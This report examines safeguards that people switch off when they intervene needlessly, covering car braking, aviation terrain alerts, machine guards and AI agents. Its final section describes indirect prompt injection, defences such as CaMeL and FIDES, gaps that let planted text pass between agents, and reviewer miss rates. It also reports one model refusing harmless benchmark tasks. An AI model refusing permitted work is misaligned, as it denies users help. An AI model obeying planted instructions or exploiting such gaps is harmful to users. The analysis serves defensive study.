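The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to the final report, however, the Volvo system was disabled because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting commands. Only the delay in Uber's own software was a response to false alarms.

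Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the true benefit may have been smaller. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority, so both systems could then run together.

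### What the delay shows about needless interventions

The false alarms that worried Uber came from perception (the sensors and the software that interprets them), not from an unnecessarily strict formal rule, so the crash isn't evidence about the drawbacks of conservative approximations. But a passenger who feels a car brake for no visible reason can't tell whether a false radar detection or an overly conservative bound caused it, and the system's operators have the same reasons to make it brake less in either case.

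Those reasons can include safety. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking, but a car that often brakes unexpectedly endangers the people behind it.

Uber's solution relied on the human operator to intervene, but Uber had weakened that safeguard a few months before the crash by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. Uber's software gave her no signal when it began to suppress braking, whereas people who switch off an alert themselves, as some pilots do, know that it is off. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

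After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages, checking the effect each time, and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the delay may have been unnecessary, but Uber had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 and improved the software that predicts where people will go. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, early enough for the car to stop without emergency braking.

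*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests another way to reduce needless braking, by giving the safety system more information instead of delaying it. In simulations with false obstacles, the safety system used lane information from the main driving software to recognise that some of the obstacles were outside the car's lane, and eased off the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. In a different simulator, the safety system warned the route planner about obstacles early enough for it to change course, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. When the planner responded late or not at all, every run ended early despite the warnings.

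## Terrain warnings and machine guards that people switch off

Uber's engineers built the braking delay into their software, and the operator in the car could not see it. Users can switch off many other safeguards themselves. Accident investigators and insurers have recorded how often pilots and factory workers do this, and sometimes why, so aviation and machine safety offer better evidence about it than robotics does.

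### A fixed clearance in place of a predicted crash

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) is meant to warn a pilot whose plane is about to hit the ground. No computer can predict exactly whether a plane will hit the ground, because that depends on what the pilot does next. TAWS instead compares the plane's position and path with a stored terrain map, and warns the pilot when the clearance falls below a fixed minimum. For Class B TAWS, which US rules require on many small turbine-powered passenger planes, the NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2017) gives this minimum as 700 feet (213 metres) in cruise and 500 feet (152 metres) in descent.

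This rule is stricter than "do not hit the ground" and stricter than the law, which lets floatplanes on commercial flights cruise as low as 500 feet above the water. A pilot can therefore fly level at 600 feet over a wide channel, legally and in no danger, and still set off the alert. The technical standard for TAWS calls this a nuisance alert, meaning an inappropriate alert that occurs during normal safe operations because of the system's design limits.

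False alarms from TAWS take up the pilot's attention and make real warnings harder to recognise, but unlike a shield, TAWS doesn't stop the pilot from flying at 600 feet. The system in many Alaskan planes has a toggle switch that turns off the spoken alerts and the warning flags on the display, and they stay off until the pilot switches them back on.

### The Ketchikan crash

On 25 June 2015, a Promech Air floatplane was bringing eight cruise-ship passengers back to Ketchikan, Alaska, from a sightseeing tour. The pilot chose a route over land that took about 25 minutes, rather than following the sea channels, which took about 30 but was less risky in low cloud. That route passes two similar mountains before turning west, and he turned after the first. The plane flew almost straight and level towards the second mountain for about 30 seconds, probably with almost no visibility. The pilot pulled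 up hard in the last two seconds, but the plane hit the mountain at about 1,600 feet, 300 feet below the top. All nine people on board died.

The display's memory, the switch in the wreckage and a passenger's photograph all confirm that the alert switch was in the "inhibit" position. The NTSB's evidence doesn't show whether the pilot had silenced the alerts himself or had failed to check the switch. Other Promech pilots told investigators that they sometimes inhibited the alerts because nuisance alerts were frequent on tours and water landings.

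The crash had other causes. The flight left late, at 12:07, and the passengers were due at their ship by 12:30. The pilot had flown tours in the area for less than two months and was following more experienced colleagues who had taken the land route. Promech's chief executive had flown a tour below the legal weather limits that day. The Associated Press' *Pilot, company culture blamed for 2015 fatal Alaska crash* (2017) reported that the NTSB blamed pilot error, the company's culture and its lack of a formal safety programme.

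These causes explain why the plane was flying towards a mountain in cloud, but not why the alerts were off. A working alert might have given the pilot part of those 30 seconds to turn away, but it might have made no difference if he had heard alerts on every tour and learned to ignore them.

The NTSB found silenced alerts in several other fatal crashes. A Cessna that crashed near Saint Mary's, Alaska, in November 2013 had spent 9,277 of its 12,206 recorded operating hours, or 76 per cent, with terrain alerts inhibited. Because these cases all come from crashes, they don't show how often pilots silence the alerts on planes that land safely, or how much silencing them raises the risk.

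### How regulators responded

The NTSB concluded that nuisance alerts, and the greater use of the inhibit switch that came with them, kept TAWS from effectively protecting planes that often fly below its thresholds. In recommendation A-17-35, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to find ways to reduce nuisance alerts while keeping the protection. In October 2016, a crash near Togiak, Alaska, killed three people, again with the alerts inhibited. In a later recommendation after that crash, the NTSB asked for alerts that don't stay off indefinitely if the pilot forgets to turn them back on.

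Lowering the cruise threshold below 500 feet for planes that may legally fly that low would silence the alert on level flights over water, but it would also shorten some real warnings. A plane sinking at 1,000 feet per minute over flat ground hits the ground 42 seconds after passing 700 feet, but only 30 seconds after passing 500.

An industry committee at RTCA, a standards organisation, instead recommended a voluntary tool for tablets and similar devices that shows the pilot an escape path (RTCA, 2020). The committee preferred it partly because developers could produce it quickly and without regulatory obstacles. The tool gives pilots better information, but it doesn't change the threshold that leads them to silence the required system.

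In March 2023, the FAA issued a notice to operators, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. The agency warned that nuisance alerts can distract pilots and that routine use of the inhibit switch can make them complacent. It also acknowledged that some planes had hit terrain they might have avoided with the alerts on. The FAA asked operators to review their training on the switch, but the notice had no legal force and didn't change the alert's design.

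### An F-16 system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes control of the aircraft instead of only warning the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told the pilot to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at the average speed of the descent.

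Auto GCAS works like a shield, but its designers put other goals ahead of preventing crashes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) ranks avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies open-source versions of the software, lists three requirements in order of importance: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid ground collisions. If the system can't confirm that its sensors are right, it does nothing. The stated reason for putting interference second is that pilots switch off systems that constantly interfere, and then lose their protection. Sudden unnecessary climbs could also disorient a pilot and cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent.

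The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and, to avoid interfering, acts only when a crash is highly likely and imminent. How long it can wait depends on how quickly the aircraft can recover. Suppose a fighter dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height each second. If it needs one second to roll level, it loses 100 metres before it starts to pull up. A pull-up at 40 metres per second squared then follows a circle of radius 200²/40, or 1,000 metres, and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or 134 metres. The recovery therefore has to start at least 234 metres above flat ground, about 2.3 seconds before impact.

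A fixed floor of 700 feet (213 metres) would be 21 metres too low to save this aircraft. It would also trigger needlessly if the aircraft flew level at 150 metres. Using the predicted path makes the intervention earlier when there is danger and later when there is not, but it requires an accurate model of the aircraft and the terrain.

Whitcomb and colleagues developed their criteria for nuisance with a pilot-activated recovery system, in which the pilot starts the automatic manoeuvre by hand. The moment when pilots choose to start it can serve as a standard for the automatic version. An intervention is a nuisance if the computer takes over while a competent pilot would still be content to continue. This standard uses what pilots accept to separate needless interventions from needed ones, which a robot shield's intervention rate counts together.

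The priorities also mean that Auto GCAS isn't sound. Its designers accepted that it would miss some crashes so that pilots would leave it on. The FAA VAIL Project credits the F-16 version with many saves and says that no F-16 had flown into the ground under control in the more than eight years since the system was installed. It gives no count of saves, flying hours or aircraft lost for other reasons, so we can't use the claim to estimate how many crashes the system prevents or misses. The Arizona flight is better evidence that the system can save an aircraft when warnings can't.

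### The trade-off in a light aircraft

Light aircraft climb much more slowly than fighters, so they have to start avoiding terrain earlier. Suppose a plane flying at 90 knots can climb at 500 feet per minute and is approaching a long ridge that rises 1,000 feet above it. If it can only climb, it has to start two minutes, or 3 nautical miles, before the ridge. If it can also turn away, banking at 30 degrees, it needs only about 380 metres, or 8 seconds. According to the FAA VAIL Project, systems for slower aircraft therefore consider at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Having more escape manoeuvres allows the system to intervene later, as with the robot shields that keep several safe regions available.

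*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) tested a version of the system that NASA designed and tuned for a light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions, with an autopilot flying the recovery, the system prevented 98.5 per cent of collisions. The paper also tested it on recorded positions from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. The system would have intervened unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of those flights, especially near airports, where planes descend to land.

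The two percentages can't be compared directly, because dangerous flights are rare. More than 30 per cent of 8,000 flights is over 2,400, or about one affected flight for every hour and a quarter in the air. If one flight in 100,000 were heading for the ground, flights with needless interventions would outnumber dangerous ones by about 30,000 to one, and a pilot could use the system for an entire career without ever needing it to intervene.

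The researchers concluded that the system needed further tuning. Their results cover only one version, so they don't show how much protection it would lose if its designers reduced the nuisance to a level pilots would accept. The recorded flights also took place without the system, so no pilot had the chance to switch it off.

### Pilots who disagree with collision alerts

Pilots can also leave a safeguard on and ignore its commands. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Their calculations assume that both pilots obey promptly.

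Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, cite a 1993 questionnaire study in which pilots reported deliberately not following the command in 24.7 per cent of alerts. They said they sometimes ignored commands, or switched off the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), when they could see the other aircraft or had learned its intentions from air traffic control. In such cases the pilot had information the system lacked, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

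In an earlier simulator study by Pritchett and Hansman, however, participants rejected the commands of a modified TCAS on 40 per cent of approaches to parallel runways, and the aircraft came too close together more often on those approaches. People who are sure that an alert is unnecessary can therefore be mistaken.

Their 1997 experiment tested whether people agree more with an alert when they can see the reason for it. Twelve people took part, including three flight instructors and three students with no flying experience. None were airline pilots. Each completed 36 runs, watching an aircraft on a parallel approach and signalling when it seemed to be turning towards them. The researchers varied the automatic alerts and whether the display showed the criterion for triggering them.

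When alerts were based on a simple boundary between the two approaches, participants reacted significantly closer to the alert if the display showed either that boundary or a more complex criterion. When alerts were based on the complex criterion, reactions were closest if the display showed it, but they varied too much for a firm conclusion. Some disagreement therefore seems to arise because people can't see what the system is reacting to. Showing them the reason doesn't reduce protection, but it is difficult when the rule is complicated.

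More recent evidence is mixed. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, by Rorie and Smith, reports tests of a helicopter system related to ACAS Xu, whose prototype networks Katz and colleagues verified. The pilots didn't override any of its collision-avoidance commands. But only two test pilots flew the equipped helicopter, both had trained extensively on the system, and the encounters were planned and took place over water. In an earlier full-motion simulation, pilots overrode commands relatively often, mainly because they were close to terrain or because the system commanded them to level off when they thought the aircraft were still too close together.

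### Guards on industrial machines

The evidence on machine guards comes from many more workplaces. Guards are meant to stop people from touching dangerous moving parts, but most enforce a stricter rule. An interlocked door, for example, stops the machine whenever someone opens it. This prevents injuries but also prevents an operator from leaning in to watch a cutting tool without touching it.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied how often people defeat such guards in German metalworking firms, and why. They worked for the country's statutory accident insurers, now represented by the umbrella organisation DGUV. In a general questionnaire, they asked people at training centres and in the insurers' inspection services to estimate how many guards were out of action. About 65 per cent of the 940 respondents were inspectors or safety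 specialists. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) summarise the results in English in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines*.

DGUV's research institute ran another survey from 2020 to 2022, described in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media.

| | Published in 2006 | Published in 2024 |
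|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of guards | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total in the newer survey doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk. The surveys covered different industries and counted different things, and in wood and metalworking firms the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. Both surveys relied on estimates rather than inspections of a random sample of machines. People who care about the problem were probably more likely to answer the newer one. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that defeated guards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in the country.

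The 2006 project also examined 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire, with the operator if possible, when they found a defeated guard during a routine visit or employees pointed one out. It covered how the guard had been defeated, for which task, what the operator gained and whether the firm tolerated it.

About a quarter of operators said that defeating the guard made work faster or more productive, and about as many said it let them see the process better. Another 9 per cent said the work couldn't be done otherwise. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), respondents rated the guards at 2.6 for blocking the view and 2.0 for slowing the work. Almost a third of operators regarded the guard as harassment and saw no need for one.

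Operators also rated the risk from the defeated guard lower than the inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators grow confident because most shifts pass without an accident. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near accidents, though the defeated guard did not necessarily cause each one.

### Does restriction cause bypass?

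People may defeat a guard because it blocks useful work, but time pressure, poor design, weak enforcement or an easy opportunity could also explain it. The reasons they give don't separate these causes well. In the general questionnaire, 22 per cent of the answers mentioned saving time, 14 per cent pressure of time or performance, and 7 per cent higher production. A guard that adds five minutes to a job is a greater burden on someone who is already late, so the guard's restrictions and time pressure often act together.

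With TAWS, it is easier to tell schedule pressure from nuisance as a motive, because silencing an alert doesn't make a plane fly faster. Schedule pressure can help explain why the Promech pilot took the shorter route, but it gives him no direct reason to silence the alerts. It could still have an indirect effect, since pilots who hurry through bad weather fly lower and hear more alerts. The Promech pilots themselves said they silenced the alerts because the alerts were a nuisance. The NTSB also cites research showing that frequent false alarms lead people to distrust alerts and then disable or ignore them. Approval prompts for AI agents raise the same concern.

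Ease of defeat clearly helps. In about three-quarters of the 202 cases, nobody had needed to make or buy a tool or key, and defeating the guard took 12 minutes on average. But the study covered only defeated guards, so it can't show whether ease explains why people defeated some guards and left others alone. The untouched guards may have been just as easy to defeat. The same limitation applies to every other feature of the defeated guards, including how much they blocked the view.

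The newer survey does compare types of guard. In it, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine only when someone reaches into the danger area. This fits the idea that people defeat safeguards less often when they are less restrictive. However, Apfeld and colleagues note that devices without physical contact are also harder to defeat by simple means, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the difference.

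Differences between tasks are more informative. In the newer survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which people most often defeat guards, 52.1 per cent named set-up and 51.1 per cent named repair. In all three, workers often need to see or precisely control moving parts. A guard obstructs set-up more than production, although it is no easier to defeat and the manager is usually the same. Time pressure may also differ, since a stopped machine produces nothing.

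The clearest evidence comes from tasks that the guard made impossible. Among machines whose guards people had defeated for automatic operation or set-up, 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. For those jobs, the restriction alone was enough to make people bypass the guard, unless the firm gave up the work. The poor design in these cases was the restriction itself, because the designer had provided no safe mode for a foreseeable task. Some respondents asked for such a mode, for example one that lets the operator watch the tool at reduced speed. This would bring the guard's rule closer to the intended one.

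When people had defeated a guard for a particular task, they failed to restore it for automatic operation in 69 per cent of cases. Habit, low perceived risk and a lack of consequences are more likely reasons for this than restriction. Almost 60 per cent of the cases came from firms that tolerated the practice, and 14 per cent of operators said their firm expected it.

In the newer survey, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had a defeated guard in firms where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9 per cent in firms where managers did not. Stricter management may help, but the difference could also arise because managers tolerate the practice where guards obstruct work most. Weak enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because people had defeated guards on more than a fifth of machines even where managers did not tolerate it.

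Among these studies, only Pritchett and Hansman's experiment changed one factor while keeping the people and situations the same. But it measured when people reacted to an alert, not whether they would switch it off. The F-16's record doesn't test the claim either, because it includes no comparison with an otherwise identical system that interferes more often.

An operator could directly test how much a stricter threshold leads pilots to inhibit alerts, using equipment that many planes already carry. The system on the Saint Mary's Cessna, for example, recorded how many hours its alerts were inhibited. The operator could set the cruise threshold at the stricter 700 feet on randomly chosen planes and just below 500 on the others, and rotate the same pilots and routes among them. Schedules, supervision and the switch would then be alike in both groups, so a difference in inhibited hours would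 be due to the threshold.

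## AI agents: blocking actions by data source and asking for approval

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or paying bills. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, such as an instruction in an email to forward the user's inbox. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Some safeguards restrict what an agent may do once it has read text from strangers. Others make it ask a person for approval before it acts, but people can switch those requests off.

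### Checking where text comes from

The intended rule is that hostile text must not steer the agent. To check this directly, a program would have to determine which text is hostile and whether it changed the agent's action, since "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone" (*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey). But a real supplier and an impostor can both write "please use our new account number", so the wording doesn't show whether the text is hostile. A language model also computes its output from all the text in its context, so a checker can't inspect the instructions separately from the data.

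Filters and special training make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but they give no guarantee. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers could get past a combination of two such defences every time.

Information-flow rules depend on where text came from instead of what it means. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, while a web page or a stranger's email is not. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data is trusted only if all of them are, and the agent may take a sensitive action only if the decision is based on trusted data. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee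 may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

As long as all hostile text is labeled untrusted, an agent that follows this rule also follows the intended one. This rule is stricter because it treats all untrusted text as hostile and assumes that everything in the context influenced the output. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's email about lunch can't then make a bank transfer.

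### An invoice the agent may not pay

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. The invoice is genuine and gives an amount and an account number. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Anyone could have sent the email, so the account number and the amount count as untrusted, and the rule blocks the payment even though the email contains no hostile text.

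In its tests, FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, used a looser rule for payments. It checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels of the recipient and the amount. An agent can satisfy this rule by paying an emailed invoice without reading it. FIDES stores the email in a hidden variable, a second model with no access to tools extracts the account number and amount, and the agent passes these to the payment tool without seeing them. FIDES permits the payment because the decision to pay comes from the user's request.

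If an impostor had sent the invoice, the agent would pay the impostor by following the same steps. The looser rule stops an email from starting a payment, but doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right account. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can also require trusted arguments, which would block the genuine invoice again.

Some of this loss comes from real uncertainty rather than from the approximation. A careful clerk also couldn't tell from the email alone whether the account number was genuine, and might phone the plumber to check. If the user had already saved the plumber's account number, the agent could use that, and the user would only need to confirm the amount.

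### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call. A planted instruction can change a value, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

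Most tests of such systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with matching attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance, but according to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30 per cent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The less strict SecureClaw system completed 59.

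An agent can fail a task because a rule blocks it or because the model writes a bad program. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program didn't do what the user wanted, and the rules blocked most of the remaining 26. Nobody attacked the agent in these runs, so every block was a false alarm. The 22 failures are harder to interpret because the same model might have completed some of those tasks if it could have read the data while working.

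To measure how much planning in advance hurts performance, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, switched off CaMeL's data policies. They divided the AgentDojo tools among teams of agents, in which a coordinator instructed the others. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed and the percentage of the 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL |
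|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised them as part of a security benchmark, so its task figures cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. Its 6.7-point loss amounts to three of those tasks.

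On the first benchmark, the two stronger models lost much less than the two weaker ones, but a strong model doesn't guarantee a small loss. On a second benchmark, about industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent, while Fable 5's fell from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent.

Most of the failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its data. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't carry out a request such as "do everything on my to-do list" unless the program anticipates what is on the list. In other cases, a tool returned data for a different machine or date from the one requested, and the program continued anyway.

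The programming interface creates another difficulty. The program has to extract values from a tool's output before the planning model has seen any output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a description of each tool's output format. They think a developer can write each description once, in advance.

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark its users would give up 13 points of task completion for no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model is immune, citing a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

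### What FIDES loses to its rule and to its interface

FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its agent may open a hidden variable and change its plan. Doing so makes the agent's context untrusted, and the rule then blocks most sensitive actions. Costa and colleagues sort tasks into three kinds by how the agent uses the data. An agent can forward three emails without reading them. To summarise them first, it can use the second model and pass the summary on unseen. But if it has to book a meeting only when an email asks for one, its next step depends on the content. Such data-dependent tasks make up about 43 per cent of the messaging and banking tasks, but 10 per cent or less of the travel and office ones.

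For the meeting, the second model could return just "yes" or "no". That answer cannot contain a planted instruction, so a designer might let the agent act on it. Costa and colleagues describe this option but did not test it.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rule switched off. None succeeded with the rule on. This count leaves out attacks that only changed what the agent told the user, such as a planted travel recommendation, because the rule isn't meant to stop them.

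Costa and colleagues also ran the harmless tasks with the rule on and off, which separates the loss due to the rule from the loss due to working with hidden variables. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed across the four AgentDojo environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rule | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES, rule off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, rule on | 50.0 | 60.8 |
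| Ordinary agent, rule on | 41.9 | 44.4 |

GPT-4o lost 23.7 points when variables were hidden and another 10.6 when the rule was applied. It often mixed up variable names or failed to use the second model. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 6.4 points from hidden variables but 16.8 from the rule, probably because it could otherwise complete more of the tasks that the rule blocked. Better models can therefore remove much of the loss from hidden variables without reducing the loss from the rule.

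The separation isn't perfect, because a model's mistake can trigger the rule. In one messaging task, GPT-4o asked for a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted. The rule also permitted a task it should have blocked. A user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious, and the agent judged by the amounts, which were trusted, without opening the descriptions.

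Hiding data is worthwhile despite its drawbacks. An ordinary agent under the same kind of rule reads everything, so its context soon becomes untrusted. It completed fewer tasks than FIDES with either model.

### Finer rules and gaps in the guarantee

Several systems from 2026 try to recover the lost tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before it runs. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the model can write another program. This could recover some tasks without loosening the rule. But the checker must treat a value as untrusted whenever its source is unknown in advance, as with a calendar entry that either the user or somebody else might have written.

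Another approach lets someone endorse untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. Randori, which allows endorsement, completed roughly twice as many but was somewhat less secure. The paper also quotes the developers of a similar system, who found that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". If they are right, a more precise algorithm wouldn't recover those tasks, and someone has to decide whether to trust the data.

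The guarantees can also fail when agents pass requests to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL, then planted an instruction in a database. The coordinator copied the text into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends data and instructions between agents separately. It stopped every attack in their tests but lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by another 7 percentage points.

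CaMeL's interpreter can also give a value the wrong label. Suppose a program sets a recipient to Ann and changes it to Ben only if an email asks for the change. If the email doesn't ask, the recipient stays Ann, and the interpreter may still label "Ann" as trusted even though the email's content determined the result.

### Asking a person

Many agents instead ask for approval before taking any action that isn't on a short list of safe ones. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, can read files on its own but asks before using other tools. This rule is very coarse because it sends both harmless and dangerous actions to a person. It also changes how information-flow rules should be judged. Kolluri and colleagues argue that in earlier tests, the protected agents never asked for help, while the unprotected agents they were compared with could act as if a person had approved everything.

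The paper that introduces Prudentia counts the approvals each design would need on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the agent the rules, so that it can take them into account when planning.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every sensitive action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
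| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Measured this way, information-flow rules let an agent do more on its own. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but the agent would then also obey an eleventh instruction that the user had overlooked. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only on completed tasks and assumed that a person would grant them, so their results don't show how carefully real people would check.

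### How carefully people check

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

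Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

This suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive, though testers who saw more prompts may also have differed in other ways. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, asking for approval more often may reduce protection if most of the requests are unnecessary.

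### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox isolates the agent's tools so that a bad command can't reach anything important. The agent can work inside the sandbox without asking permission for each step, but it can't take useful actions that need the network or the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

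Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer. Known safe actions and edits inside the project go ahead, and another language model reviews the rest. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so planted text can't reach it that way. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent asks the user.

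The reviewer works in two stages. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, a quick first check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent. But the second check raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true share after both checks could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Unlike an information-flow rule, the reviewer isn't sound even in principle. Anthropic still recommends that people check risky changes to live systems themselves.

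The reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. People caught only six that it missed. Its benefit against prompt injection depends on the model it protects. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attack attempts on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without a reviewer, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer in OpenAI's programming agent cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent.

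### Who turns the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had weakened the approval safeguard by writing a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions bypassed the safeguard entirely by starting with prompts switched off.

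These figures show that users often weaken or bypass the controls, but not that needless prompts cause them to do so. Users choose their own settings, and those who turn prompts off may be more experienced, do lower-risk work or already use a sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in a study of agent autonomy, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where it says the growth in automatic approval may partly reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

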